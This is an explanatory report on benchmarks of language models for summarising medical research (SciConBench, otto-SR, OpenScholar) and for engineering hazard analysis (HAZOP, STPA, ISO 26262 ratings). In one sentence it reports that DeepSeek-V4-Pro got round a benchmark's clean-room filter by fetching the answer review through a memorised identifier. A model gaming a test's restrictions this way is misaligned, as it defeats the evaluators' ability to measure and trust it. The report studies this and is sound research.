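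Unell and colleagues point out that users may give a correct answer a thumbs-down, for example because it is too long or misses what they wanted to know. A thumbs-up is no more reliable, since the health workers in Kano readily approved of advice that did little to improve their plans. The few people who rate answers may also differ from the many who don't. Resident physicians used the chatbot often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more. If the hospital chose its next model by these ratings, the choice would largely reflect the nurses' preferences rather than the residents'.

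## Can a model that answers questions about papers summarise a body of research reliably?

AI Consult used a summary of local treatment guidelines, and guidelines often rest on systematic reviews. Language models can answer many questions about a scientific paper, so people may also want to use them to write systematic reviews.

### The steps of a review

An early test of this kind, LitQA, had 50 multiple-choice questions about scientific research. According to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, LitQA's developers wrote it to evaluate PaperQA, a program that searches for papers, gathers evidence from them and writes an answer, searching again if it finds too little evidence. *PaperMind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets harder tasks, such as interpreting a table of results, answering a peer reviewer's criticism, and combining a paper with another source.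 For the last task, the model starts with one complete paper and can look up others.

Here is how such tests compare with the steps of a systematic review:

| Step | What the review team does | What a question-answering test covers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Decides which patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes count | Nothing, because the test supplies the question |
| Search | Looks for every study that might qualify | Finding a source that contains the answer |
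| Screening | Applies the same rules to thousands of titles, abstracts and papers | Very little |
| Data extraction | Copies out the numbers of patients, deaths and so on | A good deal |
| Risk-of-bias appraisal | Judges whether a study's design could have distorted its result | Some, if the questions ask about methods |
| Combining results | Weights the studies and averages them | Joining evidence from a few sources |
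| Stating certainty | Says how far readers should trust the average | Very little |

Of the steps in a review, data extraction is most like question answering, since "How many patients died in the treatment group?" is a question about a paper. Searching is much less like it, because a system can answer a LitQA question from any paper that contains the answer, whereas a review needs all the eligible trials, including those with conflicting results. Researchers have also been most reluctant to hand over the last steps of a review. *Exploring the use of a Large Language Model for data extraction* (2024) lists screening, extraction and appraisal as tasks that a model might assist with, and adds "(most controversially) synthesis".

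### One missing trial

Suppose that 20 trials have tested the heart drug from the first section, and that a screening tool keeps 19 of them. Its recall, the share of eligible studies that it keeps, is 95%. (Medical researchers often call this sensitivity.) The invented trials look like this:

| | Patients in each group | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Risk ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
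| Each of 19 small trials | 100 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 4.9 |
| One large trial | 5,000 | 500 | 510 | 1.02 | 281 |

The risk ratio is the share of patients who died with the drug divided by the share who died without it. To combine the trials, the team averages the logarithms of their risk ratios, giving more weight to trials that chance could have affected less:

$$\ln RR = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ln RR_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{a_i} + \frac{1}{b_i} - \frac{2}{n_i}}$$

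Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the deaths with and without the drug in trial $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of patients in each group.

With all 20 trials, the combined risk ratio is 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.06), and the review finds no clear benefit. If the tool misses the large trial, the other 19 give a ratio of 0.80 (0.65 to 0.98), and the review concludes that the drug prevents about a fifth of deaths. If it misses one of the small trials instead, the ratio stays at 0.96. Its recall is 95% in both cases, because recall counts every trial equally.

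A tool that misses one trial at random would miss the large one only one time in 20, but its mistakes may not be random. It might tend to miss trials with unusual abstracts, for example. An experienced reviewer would probably notice if a famous trial with 10,000 patients were missing, but might not notice the absence of a decisive trial that was less well known.

### A test built from Cochrane reviews

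Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested the whole process from the search to the final paragraph. Their benchmark, SciConBench, draws on the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a peer-reviewed collection that many clinicians and health officials treat as the gold standard. A language model turns each review's objectives into a question that names the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes, and the review's published conclusions serve as the reference answer. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and found 92% faithful to the original objectives. The benchmark grows every month as new reviews appear, and had 9,214 questions by October 2026.

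A system with access to the web could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusions. Jung and colleagues therefore also ran each system in what they call a clean room, where software removes search results that come from Cochrane's websites, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own titles, or appeared after the review did. The software also blocks web pages whose text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title. To make sure the original eight systems hadn't learned the answers in training, the team used 268 reviews published after the training data of all eight ended.

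In a check of 150 search results and web pages, the filter removed every copy of the reference reviews and missed only indirect traces, such as news coverage. The team closed one loophole after DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a memorised identifier to fetch a review from Europe PMC, a database of biomedical papers.

For scoring, a model splits the system's conclusion and the reference conclusion into atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, compares them. Suppose that a system's conclusion contains $n$ facts, of which the Cochrane review supports $s$ and contradicts $c$, and that the system covers $k$ of the $m$ facts in the reference conclusion. Then

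$$P = \frac{s}{n}\left(1 - \frac{c}{n}\right), \qquad R = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is factual precision, $R$ is factual recall, and factual F1 combines them and is low if either is low. For example, if the review supports 10 of a system's 20 facts and contradicts 2, precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the system covers 4 of 10 reference facts, recall is 0.40, and F1 is 0.42.

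The table shows the average F1 for the original eight systems and four that the team added later. Systems with "deep research" in their names, and DR Tulu, are agents built to search and read at length before they write.

| System | No web access | Web access | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
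| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Kimi K3 (100 questions) | 0.311 | 0.338 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.228 | 0.389 | 0.248 |
| Sonar Deep Research (100 questions) | – | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

Every system did worse in the clean room. Surprisingly, the seven models that also took the test without web access did about as well from memory as with clean-room search, with scores never differing by more than 0.045. The models' conclusions usually improved when they had access to the finished review, but barely improved when they had access only to the underlying studies. The filter may have caused some of the drop by removing harmless pages, but in the team's check only about 7% of what it removed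 was harmless.

Newer models have made some progress. In September 2026 the team tested seven of them in the clean room on 185 recent reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The questions were different from the earlier ones but probably not much easier, since Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on the earlier version and 0.323 on this one.

### How bad is a score of 0.34?

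The score doesn't mean that a third of the conclusion is right. Nobody knows what a human expert would score, because Jung and colleagues could not ask doctors to redo reviews that can take more than two years. They submitted the Cochrane reviews' own conclusions as answers, and these scored 0.95, which shows that the scoring works when the answer copies the reference. A second team of experts who reviewed the same trials would choose different details and words, and would probably score well below 0.95.

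Long answers also lose points for facts that may be true. The reference conclusions contain about 10 facts each, but GPT-5.1's conclusions in the clean room contained 53 on average. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled 66% of those as not supported and 4.5% as contradicted. A fact counts as "not supported" if it is missing from the Cochrane review text given to the judge, even if it is correct. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of the September models (0.481) and the lowest precision (0.264), as one would expect from a model that writes long answers.

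Low recall is harder to excuse, because the Cochrane reviewers thought these points worth including in a short conclusion. Even Claude Opus 5.5 missed more than half of them. The judge may be too strict about wording, since it sometimes rejected a statement for using a different medical term for nearly the same condition. But its decisions on recall matched those of each of two doctors about as often as the doctors' decisions matched each other, in 82 to 89% of cases.

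The figures on contradictions may overstate the problem. In the clean room, 73.1% of o3-deep-research's conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, but its conclusions averaged 30 facts. If the judge wrongly flagged a hypothetical 2% of facts, about 45% of 30-fact conclusions would contain a false alarm. A doctor would also want to know whether the contradiction concerned the main result or a detail.

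In practice, a clinician's software can read Cochrane reviews, so Jung and colleagues also tested three widely used products without the clean room's filter. Google's AI Mode scored 0.361, its AI Overview 0.384 and OpenEvidence 0.522. OpenEvidence, whose 270 million queries were mentioned in the section on test scores, covered about half of the reference facts, and about half of its conclusions contained at least one contradiction. When Cochrane has already answered a question, reading the review seems better than asking a model. The clean-room scores are more relevant to questions that nobody has reviewed, which a clinician has more reason to ask a model.

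### Systems that did well

PaperQA's successor, PaperQA2, was among the stronger literature systems of 2024. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenScholar* that their own system beat PaperQA2 by 7% in correctness on a new set of research questions. OpenScholar splits 45 million open-access papers into 250-word passages, selects those most relevant to a question and drafts an answer from them. The model then suggests up to three improvements to its draft, searches again if something is missing, rewrites the answer and checks the citations.

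Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 answers written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. They preferred OpenScholar's answer to the human-written one 51% of the time when it ran on a small model its developers had trained, and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without OpenScholar 32% of the time.

OpenScholar's small model tied with the human writers, and its GPT-4o version beat them. But the human writers had spent about an hour on each answer, which is closer to a quick briefing than to a systematic review. OpenScholar's advantage was mostly in coverage and organisation, though even an expert reader can overlook a missing paper. *Nature* published the work as *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (2026). Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers emphasise that such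 systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

DR Tulu's results give some reason to doubt that success on one literature test carries over to another. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's deep research system on existing benchmarks. On SciConBench, however, it came last by a wide margin. Jung and colleagues attributed this partly to how little of each paper it read, since 93% of its searches returned only short excerpts and it almost never opened a full page.

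Some of the best results come from a system that automates the separate steps of a review. The developers of otto-SR first described it in *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) as an "end-to-end agentic workflow". They said that it had reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they put at about 12 years of ordinary work. Their revised abstract, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, is more modest and describes the automation of screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment. It compares otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on the first two:

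| Task | Test material | otto-SR (%) | Researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping eligible studies | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | 96.7 | 81.7 |
| Rejecting ineligible studies | The same | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1 | 79.7 |

By these figures, the researchers would miss the large heart trial nearly one time in five, and otto-SR would miss it about one time in 30. A review team that has measured its own recall may worry less about a tool with 97% recall. The human figure for extraction is also believable, because in the user study of *SciDaSynth*, a tool that helps people extract data, individual researchers stayed below 90% accuracy on simple questions with or without the tool.

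Each study in the test had about nine data points. At 93.1% accuracy, nearly half the studies would contain at least one error if errors were spread evenly, though they probably cluster in the difficult papers. The same calculation for the researchers gives almost nine studies in ten.

The mix of studies also matters for screening. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tested six models on material from 23 Cochrane reviews, starting with a balanced set, in which eligible and ineligible papers are equally common. In real searches, almost all the papers are ineligible. otto-SR's test on the 12 Cochrane reviews included 146,276 citations and only 114 eligible studies. A tool with the accuracy in the table would keep about 110 of the eligible studies and about 3,070 others, so 97% of what it kept would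 be ineligible, compared with 2% on a balanced set. Cutting 146,276 citations to about 3,200 would still save a lot of reading.

In those 12 reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64. Some of the extra studies may be new, since the developers were updating the reviews as well as repeating them. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero eligible studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. By the usual way of calculating quartiles, that means three of the 12 reviews lost at least one study. After two people had checked the output, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result.

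All of this evidence comes from otto-SR's developers. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, they had not released the system to the public as of 2026, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The comparison with graduate-level researchers also doesn't show how otto-SR would compare with an experienced Cochrane team.

These results are consistent with the low scores on SciConBench. Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 attempts and found mistakes in synthesis in 18 and mistakes in searching for or choosing sources in 6. Otto-SR did best at screening and extraction. Its developers relied on statistical formulas and human checks for the combined results, and they didn't test whether it could write the conclusions. Models seem better at the repetitive steps of a review than at deciding what the evidence as a whole shows.

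### Invented references and invented numbers

Question-answering tests usually check the answer but not the reference behind it. Asai and colleagues found that 78 to 90% of the papers GPT-4o cited from memory did not exist. Searching largely solves that problem because the system can cite papers it has retrieved. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts', but a real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

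By 2026, Jung and colleagues were seeing a different kind of invention in some of the logs, where the model had searched properly but then reported a precise effect size or reduction in risk that appeared in none of the sources it had retrieved. This may be harder to catch than an invented reference. Anyone can find out in a minute that a paper doesn't exist, but checking a number means reading the paper, and perhaps several others that the number could have come from.

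*A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns of a related problem, in which a summary reflects what the model learned in training rather than the papers it retrieved. The SciConBench scores are consistent with this, since models with clean-room search did no better overall than models without search. Even when a summary's references are genuine, the model may not have based its conclusions on them.

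### Conclusions that go beyond the studies

A model can answer every question about a trial correctly and still draw too broad a conclusion from it. For example, it might correctly report that all the patients were men under 65, then write that the drug prevents deaths after a heart attack, without mentioning the patients' sex or age.

Jung and colleagues examined 30 conclusions by hand and give examples of errors, but do not report how often they occurred. One Cochrane review found that programmes for young children with obesity "may slightly improve health-related quality of life". Sonar Reasoning Pro wrote that such programmes produce "clinically meaningful reductions" in body mass index and consistently improve exercise and diet. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro called the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease and cited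 "high-quality evidence". The Cochrane reviewers considered the evidence on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and of low to very low certainty.

Their example of a reversed result, about surgery for bleeding in the brain, is less clear. According to o3-deep-research, large trials had found no significant improvement from early open surgery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. These statements could both be true, because open surgery is only one way to remove a clot. But a surgeon who read only the model's version would be much more pessimistic about surgery than one who read the review.

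Factual F1 gives such errors little weight. An exaggerated claim of benefit counts as one wrong fact among 30, the same as a wrong trial length.

### Weak and retracted studies

A careful summary can still mislead if it relies on bad studies. OpenScholar ranks passages mainly by their relevance to the question, and gives some weight to how often other papers cite the source. Neither measures quality, and researchers sometimes keep citing a flawed paper for years. In 6 of the 20 SciConBench logs, models chose sources poorly, for example by reading older studies when newer and better ones were available, or by using studies that didn't fit the question.

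Models can appraise studies to some extent, but they need the full text. *Zero shot interpretable biomedical literature appraisal* tested how well OpenAI models judge the quality of clinical trials, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.391 when given the full text. With only the title and abstract, the models scored 0.1 or less. This is a problem for literature systems that work from excerpts, as DR Tulu mostly does, or that have only the abstracts of paywalled papers, as OpenScholar often does.

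Otto-SR's developers report much higher agreement, 0.98, on ROB2, the standard checklist for bias in randomised trials. They used a different measure, which can give partial credit for near misses, so the two figures aren't comparable. ROB2 takes a lot of work for people too. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool in which a model suggests answers and supporting passages and an expert reviews them. Its developers collected 521 assessments, each with about 17 questions, during a real review of trials in children.

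A retracted paper's text may still look sound, so a system has to check the paper's status when it writes a summary. OpenScholar's tests used a stored collection of papers that ended in January 2023, and a stored copy doesn't change when a journal retracts the original. SciConBench wouldn't directly detect the use of retracted papers either, because it scores only the final conclusion. A system that relied on a retracted trial would get full marks if it happened to reach the same conclusion as Cochrane.

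### From a summary to a guideline

None of these studies examined how a model's summary was used in a guideline or treatment decision. Asai and colleagues measured which answers experts preferred, and otto-SR's developers assessed the studies selected, the data extracted and the combined results. Jung and colleagues state that their scores don't measure how errors affect decisions.

A guideline committee might catch a mistake in a summary, since its members often know the main trials in their field. Expecting them to catch it is what Raman and colleagues call an outcome assumption, and the example of the health workers in Kano is a reason not to take it for granted.

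The three Cochrane reviews in which otto-SR's update changed the statistical significance would be good cases to study. A committee that received one of those updates might rewrite its advice, or it might wait for another trial because the result was so close to the significance threshold.

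## What has been shown about language models in engineering risk assessment?

Engineers cannot check a list of hazards as definitively as a guideline committee can check a summary against the original trials, because most of the accidents on the list have never happened. They therefore search for hazards with methods that take them through a system in a fixed order, and most tests of language models in this field give the model one of these methods to follow.

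### Three ways to look for hazards

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a standard method for chemical plants. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) traces it to Imperial Chemical Industries in the 1960s. According to guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, it spread through the chemical industry after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) explains that plants need a HAZOP before they start operating and have to update it every few years.

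A team with experience of the plant splits the drawings into short sections, called nodes, and writes down what each node should do. The team then looks for possible deviations by applying standard guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to that intended behaviour. Open Lab's *HCI HAZOP* follows the same procedure. For each deviation, the team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether the plant needs more protection.

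Suppose that the node is a cooling line. A pump sends water through a valve to a jacket around a reactor, whose contents give off heat as they react. For "no flow", the worksheet might start like this:

| Entry | What anyone who knows reactors could write | What the team has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The pump stops | Whether the standby pump uses the same power supply (site drawings) |
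| Cause | Someone has left a valve shut | Whether this has happened after earlier repairs (maintenance history) |
| Consequence | The reactor overheats and may burst | How many minutes that takes with the batches people actually load (operators, laboratory tests) |
| Safeguard | A high-temperature alarm | Whether the sensor works, and whether anyone still reacts to an alarm that sounds every night (maintenance history, operators) |
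| Safeguard | A relief valve | Whether it is big enough, and whether another valve can cut it off (calculations, site drawings) |

A language model could fill in the middle column from textbooks, and the result would look much like a finished HAZOP. But whether anyone gets hurt often depends on the answers in the right-hand column. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the accident at Texas City, where the plant had put off maintenance, and the operators had inadequate procedures and a control board that didn't give them accurate information. A model with only the plant's drawings could not have known most of this.

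*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as a bottom-up method. The analyst lists every component, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. A leaking seal on the cooling pump might get 7 × 4 × 3 = 84, and the team would deal with higher-scoring failures first. FMEA is weaker at finding hazards that don't require a component to fail. At the Williams plant, for example, closing a working valve could cut the reboiler off from its relief valve.

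System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines decisions as well as components. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw a diagram of the controllers (people or machines), the actions they can take and the information they get back. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. To find unsafe actions, the analyst checks whether each action could cause a hazard if the controller fails to take it, takes it, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time.

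Letting hot water into the reboiler is an unsafe control action whenever the path to the relief valve is closed. The last step is to work out why someone might do it, for example because the control panel doesn't show the valve's position, and to add a constraint that prevents it.

### Early tests with ChatGPT

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, used ChatGPT for part of an STPA of a water heater. They described three versions of the heater, from a plain tank with a thermometer to one with valves and a heat exchanger. They asked it 78 questions, such as whether turning the heater on too early could push the water above 90 °C. Both are experienced STPA users, and they marked every word of the replies as useful, correct but not useful, or wrong.

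ChatGPT's replies contained something useful 64% of the time and something wrong 59% of the time. The share of wrong words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still far simpler than a real plant. One reply included the false claim that a valve letting water into the tank doesn't affect the temperature of the water coming out.

Much of the search for errors was done with the guide words before ChatGPT saw a question, so it only had to judge the errors they had produced. Diemert and Weber also told it that there were no other dangerous events. Without that instruction, it had started to suggest some, such as the tank freezing. The instruction made the replies easier to mark, but it removed the part of the job where a model might contribute most. They recorded only the first reply to each question, so the study doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have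 given the same answers twice.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to automatic emergency brakes and to a system that manages electricity demand. In the simplest arrangement, experts gave ChatGPT little more than the names of the system and the method. The journal version, published in 2025, concludes that ChatGPT may be too unreliable to use without human intervention, but that a carefully designed collaboration could outperform human experts.

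ChatGPT has made frequent errors when applying STPA, a hazard analysis method. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a workshop presentation at MIT, describes giving ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asking it for the hazards of a communications satellite. None of the hazards it listed complied with the handbook. Many were component failures, such as "Thermal Control System Malfunction", which belong in an FMEA. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites another study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced.

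Conventional software can do some of the search. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of error, and the language model only fills in the slots. The model therefore can't skip "open the hot water", but it would still have to identify the closed valve as the circumstance that makes this action dangerous.

### A worksheet that looks like the experts'

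Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) report the clearest results for process plants in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same plant drawing and had each produce HAZOP worksheets dozens of pages long. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37% of the scenarios they produced were valid.

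Both results can be true because a worksheet can resemble a good one without making sense. For example, "Loss of cooling water raises the reactor temperature" and "Loss of cooling water lowers the reactor temperature" differ by one word in eight, so they would score 88% similarity on a simple count of shared words.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet. At the study's validity rates, about 7 to 13 of those would be valid, and an engineer would have to find and delete more than 20 invalid ones. The safeguards the models listed were mostly procedures for people to follow, rather than devices such as automatic shutdowns. The models in this study are fairly old, and newer ones may well produce more valid scenarios.

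*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) reports a similar contrast for other engineering documents. The models' documents scored very close to the experts' on a text-similarity measure, but a manual comparison found unsupported estimates, requirements set too early and a tendency to overspecify. In a hazard analysis, an invented failure rate for a pump could lead a team to leave out a safeguard.

Results for FMEA look somewhat better. Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024) report in *FMEA Builder* that models can correctly generate over half of the key content of an FMEA for industrial equipment. Collier and colleagues (2025) tested models on six consumer products in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* According to Siddique, the models were adequate at suggesting possible hazards but struggled when the assessment needed numbers. This is roughly what one would expect if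 models have learned how equipment and products generally fail but have no data on the particular item being assessed.

### Rating the danger of a runaway car

The largest comparison with expert analyses is in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Engineers rate each case for severity (S), exposure (E), meaning how often the situation arises, and controllability (C), where a high number means that the driver can do little to avoid harm. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, turns these ratings into a safety class. The lowest class is QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough, followed by A, B, C and D, with D the strictest.

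If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding them. A total below 7 gives QM, 7 gives class A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A one-point error in any rating can therefore put a case in the wrong class.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases, giving each model three worked examples with every case. GPT-5.5 had the best F1, 0.261, averaged over the safety classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. It put 41.5% of the cases in the right class. A set of simple rules, one of which gives every case involving a pedestrian or cyclist the highest severity, had an F1 of 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

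Two engineers checked the expert ratings and other labels for each case and agreed on about 90% of them. A senior colleague settled the rest. The categories are evidently clear enough for people to apply fairly consistently, though agreement was probably easier because the engineers were reviewing others' completed analyses rather than starting from scratch.

Some of the models' mistakes were overcautious. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the road 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts thought the driver could easily avoid a collision and rated C as 1. The model rated it as 3, which raised the class from B to D. A manufacturer that followed the model would spend money on unnecessary safeguards.

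The opposite mistake, rating a case as QM when it needs a safety class, is more dangerous. Models did this in 14.9% of the cases that experts had put in A, B or C, and in 41.0% when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first. For class C, the strictest in the data, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet one Qwen model's overall accuracy rose from 24% to 53% with written reasoning, probably because it chose QM more often and QM is common in the data. A company that compared only overall accuracy might therefore choose the more dangerous prompt.

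Wu and colleagues conclude that models often describe hazards plausibly but are weak at rating them. Their scores only partly support the claim about describing hazards. With worked examples, the models scored nearly 1 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but the input already listed the road users. No model scored above 0.200 for the chain of events leading to the accident. That score may be somewhat unfair, because Wu and colleagues fault one description for leaving out that the road ran downhill when the scenario they print beside it doesn't mention a slope.

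Every case also stated the malfunction, so the models didn't have to find it. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can work out the consequences of a known fault in different traffic situations, which is useful but much narrower than a full hazard analysis.

### Do safety exams help?

Several benchmarks test safety knowledge more directly. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) has 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground operations, aviation rules and related subjects. The best model scored 82.7%, up from about 75% in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored around 95%, but in an informal conference quiz with few participants. For nuclear power, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) uses the exam that American reactor operators take.

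*LabSafety Bench* (2024) comes closer to hazard analysis. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, plus 404 descriptions of laboratory work in which a model must identify hidden dangers and predict what could go wrong. None of the 19 models tested was flawless, and they adapted poorly to complex scenarios. The benchmark's paper, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, concludes that models remain far from reliable enough for safe laboratory operation.

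It isn't clear that a better score on such questions means a better hazard analysis. Nobody seems to have ranked models on one of these tests and checked whether experts rank their hazard analyses in the same order. The car results give a reason for doubt. With worked examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.259 on the safety classes, compared with 0.208 for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the smaller of two Qwen models also beat the larger one. If larger models aren't consistently better at rating hazards, a few extra points on an exam may not mean much either. (These gaps come from one fault and one set of prompts, so they are weak evidence.)

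Even the laboratory scenarios are easier than a site visit in one respect. Each one contains a danger by design, so the model does not have to determine whether there is one.

### The missing answer key

Siddique gives several reasons why safety engineering has no equivalent of the coding tests that software developers use, including that the right answer depends on the setting. If a robot's arm moves unexpectedly, the danger is low on a supervised factory floor, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not recognise a warning. Unless a benchmark specifies the setting, none of these ratings can be marked wrong.

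Experts also have legitimate disagreements. Siddique believes that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into an accident) for the same system. This claim doesn't come from an experiment, but it fits the fact that engineers choose how finely to divide a system. One analyst may list "loss of cooling" as a single hazard where another lists three, and a program that counts matches would then report two missed hazards.

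The most serious difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of hazards. The Williams analysis would have looked complete in 2002, and a model that reproduced it would have scored 100% while omitting the closed valve, the hazard that killed two people. A better model that included the valve would have scored lower, because the valve would have counted as a false entry. Scoring a model against an expert worksheet can therefore show how closely it matches the experts, but not whether it finds hazards they missed.

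One way to estimate how much is missing is to compare two independent searches, as ecologists do when they count fish. If the first search finds $n_1$ hazards, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a team finds 20 hazards, a model finds 18 real ones, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is 24, and the two lists together contain 23, so about one is missing. But this assumes that the searches miss different things. If the team and the model rely on the same textbooks, they will tend to miss the same unusual hazards, and the estimate will be too low.

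Past accidents can also supply part of an answer key. Researchers could give a model the 2001 drawings of the Williams plant and see whether it notices the valve. But the accident report has been public since 2016, so a current model may have seen it in training. Unpublished near misses would make a better test, but Siddique points out that companies usually don't share their incident records because of liability and intellectual property.

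The shortage of data affects current research. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, compare set-ups and ask experts for their opinion because too few industrial HAZOPs are available to test against. According to *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), the literature had no structured dataset of STPA results. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, had people who knew a portable water-production system review a model's analysis of it. Such reviewers should catch entries that make no sense, but they may overlook what the model left out because they start from its list.

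Repeatability would be easier to measure, since it needs no answer key. A researcher could run the same request 20 times and count how often each hazard appears. Fraunhofer IKS warns in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that simple requests often produce inconsistently structured output, and Liang and Sin list reproducibility among the unsolved problems. Human teams probably wouldn't produce the same list twice either, but an engineer who runs a model only once can't tell whether a second run would have listed a serious hazard that the first missed.

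### Second opinion or first draft?

Most researchers in this field want models to help a human team, and a model can do this without being very good. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that if an engineer finds 80% of the hazards, a model finds 70%, and their misses are unrelated, only 6% will be missed by both. Together they would find 94%, because the weaker model would still catch most of the hazards the engineer missed.

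Siddique thinks that this may fail badly in practice, because an engineer who reads the model's draft first will search less well afterwards. The two positions fit into one formula:

$$Q = a + (1 - a)\,r\,h$$

Here $a$ is the share of real hazards in the model's draft, $h$ is the share the engineer would find alone, and $r$ is the fraction of that ability the engineer keeps after reading the draft. $Q$ is the share found in the end. The optimistic calculation sets $r$ to 1.

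Siddique builds $r$ from four assumptions. Engineers can still find 80% of the possible hazards given how the draft divides up the system, but they spend only 30% of their effort looking for new ones because checking the draft takes the rest. Because they doubt themselves, they keep only 70% of the hazards they find that the model missed. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes also cut the available time to 60% of what it was. Multiplying these four figures gives an $r$ of about 0.10. If the engineer alone would find 85% of the hazards and the model 65%, the two together find only 68%, much less than the engineer alone.

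With the same engineer and model, the draft does no harm as long as $r$ is at least 0.67. The disagreement is therefore about whether an engineer who has read a draft keeps at least two-thirds of the ability to find what it missed. Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering.

Siddique suggests instead that the engineer finish an analysis before asking the model what is missing, which gives 90% under similar assumptions. The formula partly guarantees this result, because it assumes that the engineer keeps every hazard already found and can only gain from the model. Still, the order seems sensible and adds little work. Siddique also calculates 88% for three engineers and a model that work separately and then combine their lists, but by the same formula the three engineers would reach almost 88% without the model.

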